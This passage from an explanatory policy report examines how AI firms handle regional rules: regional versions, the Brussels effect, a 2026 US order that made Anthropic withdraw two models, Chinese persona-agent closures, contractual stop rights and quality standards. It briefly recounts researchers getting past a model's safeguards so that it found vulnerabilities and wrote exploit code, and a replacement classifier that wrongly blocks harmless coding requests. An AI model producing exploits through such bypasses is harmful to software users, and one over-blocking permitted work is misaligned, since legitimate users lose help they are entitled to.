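Versions also become inconsistent, as the code on Knight Capital's servers did. If the lender corrects the wage fault in the Frankfurt version but forgets the Hanoi one, applicants in Hanoi will keep getting wrongful refusals, and the central team may believe it has solved the problem.

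Regional versions work only if the firm can tell which version each user should get. A lender knows its applicants' addresses, but an applicant in Lyon who wants a loan in Colorado has a claim to both regions' versions. The lender could give her the protections of both, which would apply the strictest-rule approach to a single customer.

### Do EU rules become the global default?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of European rules abroad the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In her account, firms apply an EU rule worldwide when the European market is too big to abandon and making separate versions would cost more than following the rule everywhere. Governments elsewhere may then copy the rule into their own laws.

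Apple has applied one EU requirement worldwide and limited another to the EU. After the EU adopted a law requiring a common charging socket, Apple put that socket in the iPhones it sold everywhere from September 2023. When another EU law required it to allow other firms' app stores in March 2024, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU. Using a different socket elsewhere would have required separate production, but Apple could restrict the app stores to the EU with little more than a check on the user's location.

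AI products look more like the app store, in that firms can vary them by region. Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its US launch, and at first offered Europeans only text chat. Similarly, a lender could show applicants in Frankfurt a button for requesting human review and hide it from applicants in Hanoi.

Duties that affect how a developer trains a model are harder to confine to one region, as the dispute between Christoph and Iradukunda suggested. The copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an example. Its limits on collecting training data from websites apply wherever the website is based, as Kyrychenko and colleagues point out. The Code binds only the firms that sign it, although Kyrychenko and colleagues treat it as binding on every foreign firm that wants to sell in the EU. Still, a signatory that respects the limits will probably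 sell the resulting model everywhere.

This suggests that some kinds of control will spread more widely than others. A model trained not to resist shutdown will behave the same way in Seoul as in Frankfurt. A stop button is cheap enough that most firms would leave it in for every market. Trained supervisors and reviewers cost money for every hour they work, so firms have good reason to employ them only where the law requires it.

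The EU's delay also weakens its influence. In December 2026, human supervision will be a binding duty in South Korea and Vietnam, but not yet under the AI Act. In 2024, Colorado adopted risk categories much like the EU's, but it has since dropped them.

### Anthropic withdraws two models from everyone

The third option is to withhold or withdraw a product. In June 2026, an American order led a developer to withdraw two models worldwide because the developer could not divide its users in the way the order required.

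Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The letter told it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including employees who were foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

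Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A regional version would not have solved this, because the order applied by nationality, barring a German engineer in Texas but not an American in Paris. Online services can usually determine a user's location more reliably than their nationality.

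The government's reasons are less clear. It disclosed no specific national-security finding, as Perez notes, so much of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

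Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, although outsiders could check its claim about other models.

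The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made security commitments. The company promised to give the government early access to important new models, share information about serious bypasses and provide computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

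Neither of Anthropic's statements includes a figure for lost revenue. Some of the disruption continued after the models returned, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

Customers also faced disruption. If the lender's loan agent had run on Fable 5, all five offices would have lost it that Friday evening, including Denver, where most staff and applicants were Americans whom the order did not target. The lender could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, but it would have had to test the unfamiliar model before letting it refuse loans.

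Partial restoration would have brought different problems, because US export law can treat letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the country as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that firms might need controls on internal tools and agents that automatically send requests to a restricted model. A Korean citizen in the Denver office could break the rule just by opening a loan file if the agent then sent it to the model.

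Delaying a release disrupts fewer people than withdrawing a product they already use. In the same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Perez notes that the delay rested on voluntary agreements and that OpenAI complied under protest.

### ByteDance and Alibaba close their custom agents

The Chinese withdrawals of July 2026 affected only one feature in one country. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, had let people create their own "agents", meaning characters with a fixed personality. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes these from agents that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking.

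China's measures on human-like services were due to take effect on 15 July. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026) reports that Doubao told users on 3 July that its custom companion feature would close on 15 July. A day later, Qwen announced that it would close human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its broader agent functions on 15 July. Existing characters stopped working, but users could still view their settings and old conversations for a time. The data would be unrecoverable after 15 October, according to TechNode (2026).

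Reports differ on the reasons the firms gave. The Next Web reports that Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments", and *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) also reports that it blamed a product adjustment. But *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules. Neither company answered Caixin's questions for *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026).

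Analysts were more willing to explain the closures. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) concluded that the features would stay offline until the companies worked out how to comply. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator whom Ma and Zhang interviewed, suggested that the companies wanted both to comply and to spend less on products that earned little.

The timing strongly supports the regulatory explanation, especially since Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. But the measures didn't ban companion characters for adults, and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. ByteDance therefore seems to have moved the regulated activity out of its main app rather than ended it. Analysts cited by Lv expected other firms to do the same.

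That would make sense under the measures, which leave providers to judge what counts as "sustained emotional interaction". Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that a service must undergo a safety assessment when, among other triggers, it passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. If regulators counted all of the app's users, not only those who talked to characters, a minor feature could bring the whole app under review.

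Much of the harm fell on users. Some had modelled characters on dead relatives, and others lost a companion they had talked to every day for two years. In September, Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported that some users described an "emotional void". Critics of the closures argued that the companies could instead have required identity checks or payment, either of which might have kept children out without ending the service for adults.

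The closures may not have reduced the risk the measures address. Just Security found that smaller companion apps kept running, so users could move to them. It also found that Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the app "may" require age verification, and that a child could get around identity checks by registering with an adult's number. If the users most attached to their characters move to apps with weaker safeguards, the withdrawal protects the large firm more than those users.

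### Stop rights and oversight duties in contracts

Firms can also divide control by contract. Customers want this because they often can't stop software that runs on a vendor's servers. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says some companies ask AI vendors for rights resembling a kill switch before any law requires them. Large companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on an AI feature in software they already use. The interview gives no figures on how many customers ask for or get such rights.

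A useful clause needs to be specific. For the lender, it might require the vendor to stop all new loan decisions within 15 minutes of a call from one of three named employees, confirmed by a code. It would also cover what happens to loans the agent has approved but not yet paid out, how long the vendor keeps the logs, and who must agree before the agent restarts. The restart terms matter because none of the stop laws settles who must agree. A clause that gives the lender "the right to suspend the service" might only end the lender's duty to pay, while the agent keeps sending letters.

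The lender would also have to decide when to use this contractual right, whereas under the proposed federal bill a government official would decide. Bhargava advises companies to set out in their governance rules when to slow a system down and when to stop it.

Providers use contracts to pass duties in the other direction, to their customers. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires customers that use its models for consumer-facing loan decisions to have a qualified professional review each decision before it becomes final. For the lender, that would be prior approval, which is stricter than the later review that the law requires most of its five offices to give applicants. Anthropic could cut off a lender it caught breaking the policy, but it can't see whether the professional reads each file or, like the clerk, signs everything.

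For Fable 5, Anthropic also required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It acknowledged that this made its dealings with customers harder. A German lender, for example, would have to justify the retention under the GDPR.

Under the AI Act, a provider will be able to pass some duties to deployers without negotiation, by assigning tasks in the instructions that deployers must follow. The CEN-CENELEC draft *prEN 18286* (2025), an early version of the European quality-management standard, lets instructions require the deployer to take human oversight and logging measures, so that people affected by the system can report problems. For example, a small employer that buys software to score job applicants may have its supervision duties set out in a manual it did not help write.

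A contract can determine who pays, but it doesn't remove a legal duty. If the lender's agent discriminates, a regulator can act against the lender whatever the vendor has promised. Bhargava expects more American states to reject the defence that a firm did not control the model. Proving who caused the harm is also difficult when a customer has fine-tuned a vendor's model on its own data, because the model, the data and the supervision all contribute.

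Bargaining power limits this option as well. A global bank can probably get a 15-minute stop clause, while a firm with ten employees has to accept standard terms. A government order usually overrides a vendor's promise to keep a service running, so a contract would have done little to protect Fable 5's customers in June.

### One management system for many laws

Under the fifth option, the lender would keep one list of its own controls, such as staff training and stop drills, and record which laws each control helps it meet. A single drill in which a supervisor stops the agent could then produce evidence for several countries.

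| Record the lender keeps | Where it helps | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Timed stop drill | EU once the duties apply, Vietnam, South Korea | That anyone would stop the agent during a real fault |
| Supervisor's training and authority | EU once the duties apply, South Korea, Colorado | That the supervisor examined a particular case |
| File on one reviewed refusal | EU, Colorado, China | That the running agent is safe |
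| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Customers' purchasing checks | That this agent has a working stop |
| Compliance with EN 18286 | EU duty to have a quality-management system | That the agent meets Article 14 on human oversight |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows that an outside auditor has examined how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. The organisation defines which activities the certificate covers and chooses suitable controls, though it must justify what it leaves out. The standard's advice on switching features off is only guidance, so an auditor can certify a firm without testing whether its AI systems can be shut down.

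Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. Seventeen months later, it could not separate foreign nationals from its other users. The certificate does not certify that ability, so a customer should ask a certified vendor exactly which users it can cut off and how quickly.

The legal value of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate varies by jurisdiction. Texas's AI statute can protect a firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the firm substantially follows NIST's framework or another recognised one. In the EU, the certificate creates no presumption of compliance. According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post by adamleonsmith on the European draft, a standard written for the AI Act can't let the provider pick controls from a list as freely as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

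EN 18286 is the European alternative. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The October publication date in the European Parliament's note probably refers to this step.

The standard's legal effect is narrower than some of its publicity suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes a statement that the standard addresses human oversight. The 2025 draft required providers to define verifiable human oversight requirements for each system and test the system against measurable limits. Providers choose those limits, so the lender might require a stop to reach every connected service within ten seconds and record the result of each test. In the draft's table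 of the legal duties it covers, the main entry is Article 17, on quality management, and Article 14, on human oversight, does not appear.

A provider can therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still sell a system that people can't supervise effectively, if it sets a weak oversight requirement and carefully tests the system against it. The unfinished standard on human oversight is meant to close that gap. The certification body BSI (2026) presents EN 18286 certification as one route to presumed compliance. However, the presumption comes from following the cited standard, and the certificate is only evidence that the provider has done so.

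Regulators outside Europe may give weight to a firm's compliance with EN 18286, the European standard for AI quality management systems, but they don't have to accept it. South Korea's science ministry would still check whether the firm had published the name of a responsible person. Colorado's attorney general would want to know what the reviewer read before confirming a particular refusal. Even with a well-run quality system in Europe, the firm couldn't show this unless its Colorado office had kept the file.

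Setting up a quality-management system is expensive for a small provider. Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated in a 2021 study for the European Commission that a new one would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. A firm that already has a similar system for medical devices would pay less. The estimate predates the final AI Act and EN 18286.

Firms also have to keep revising the map as laws change. A firm that had matched its controls to Colorado's 2024 statute had to redo the Colorado part of its map when the state replaced that statute.
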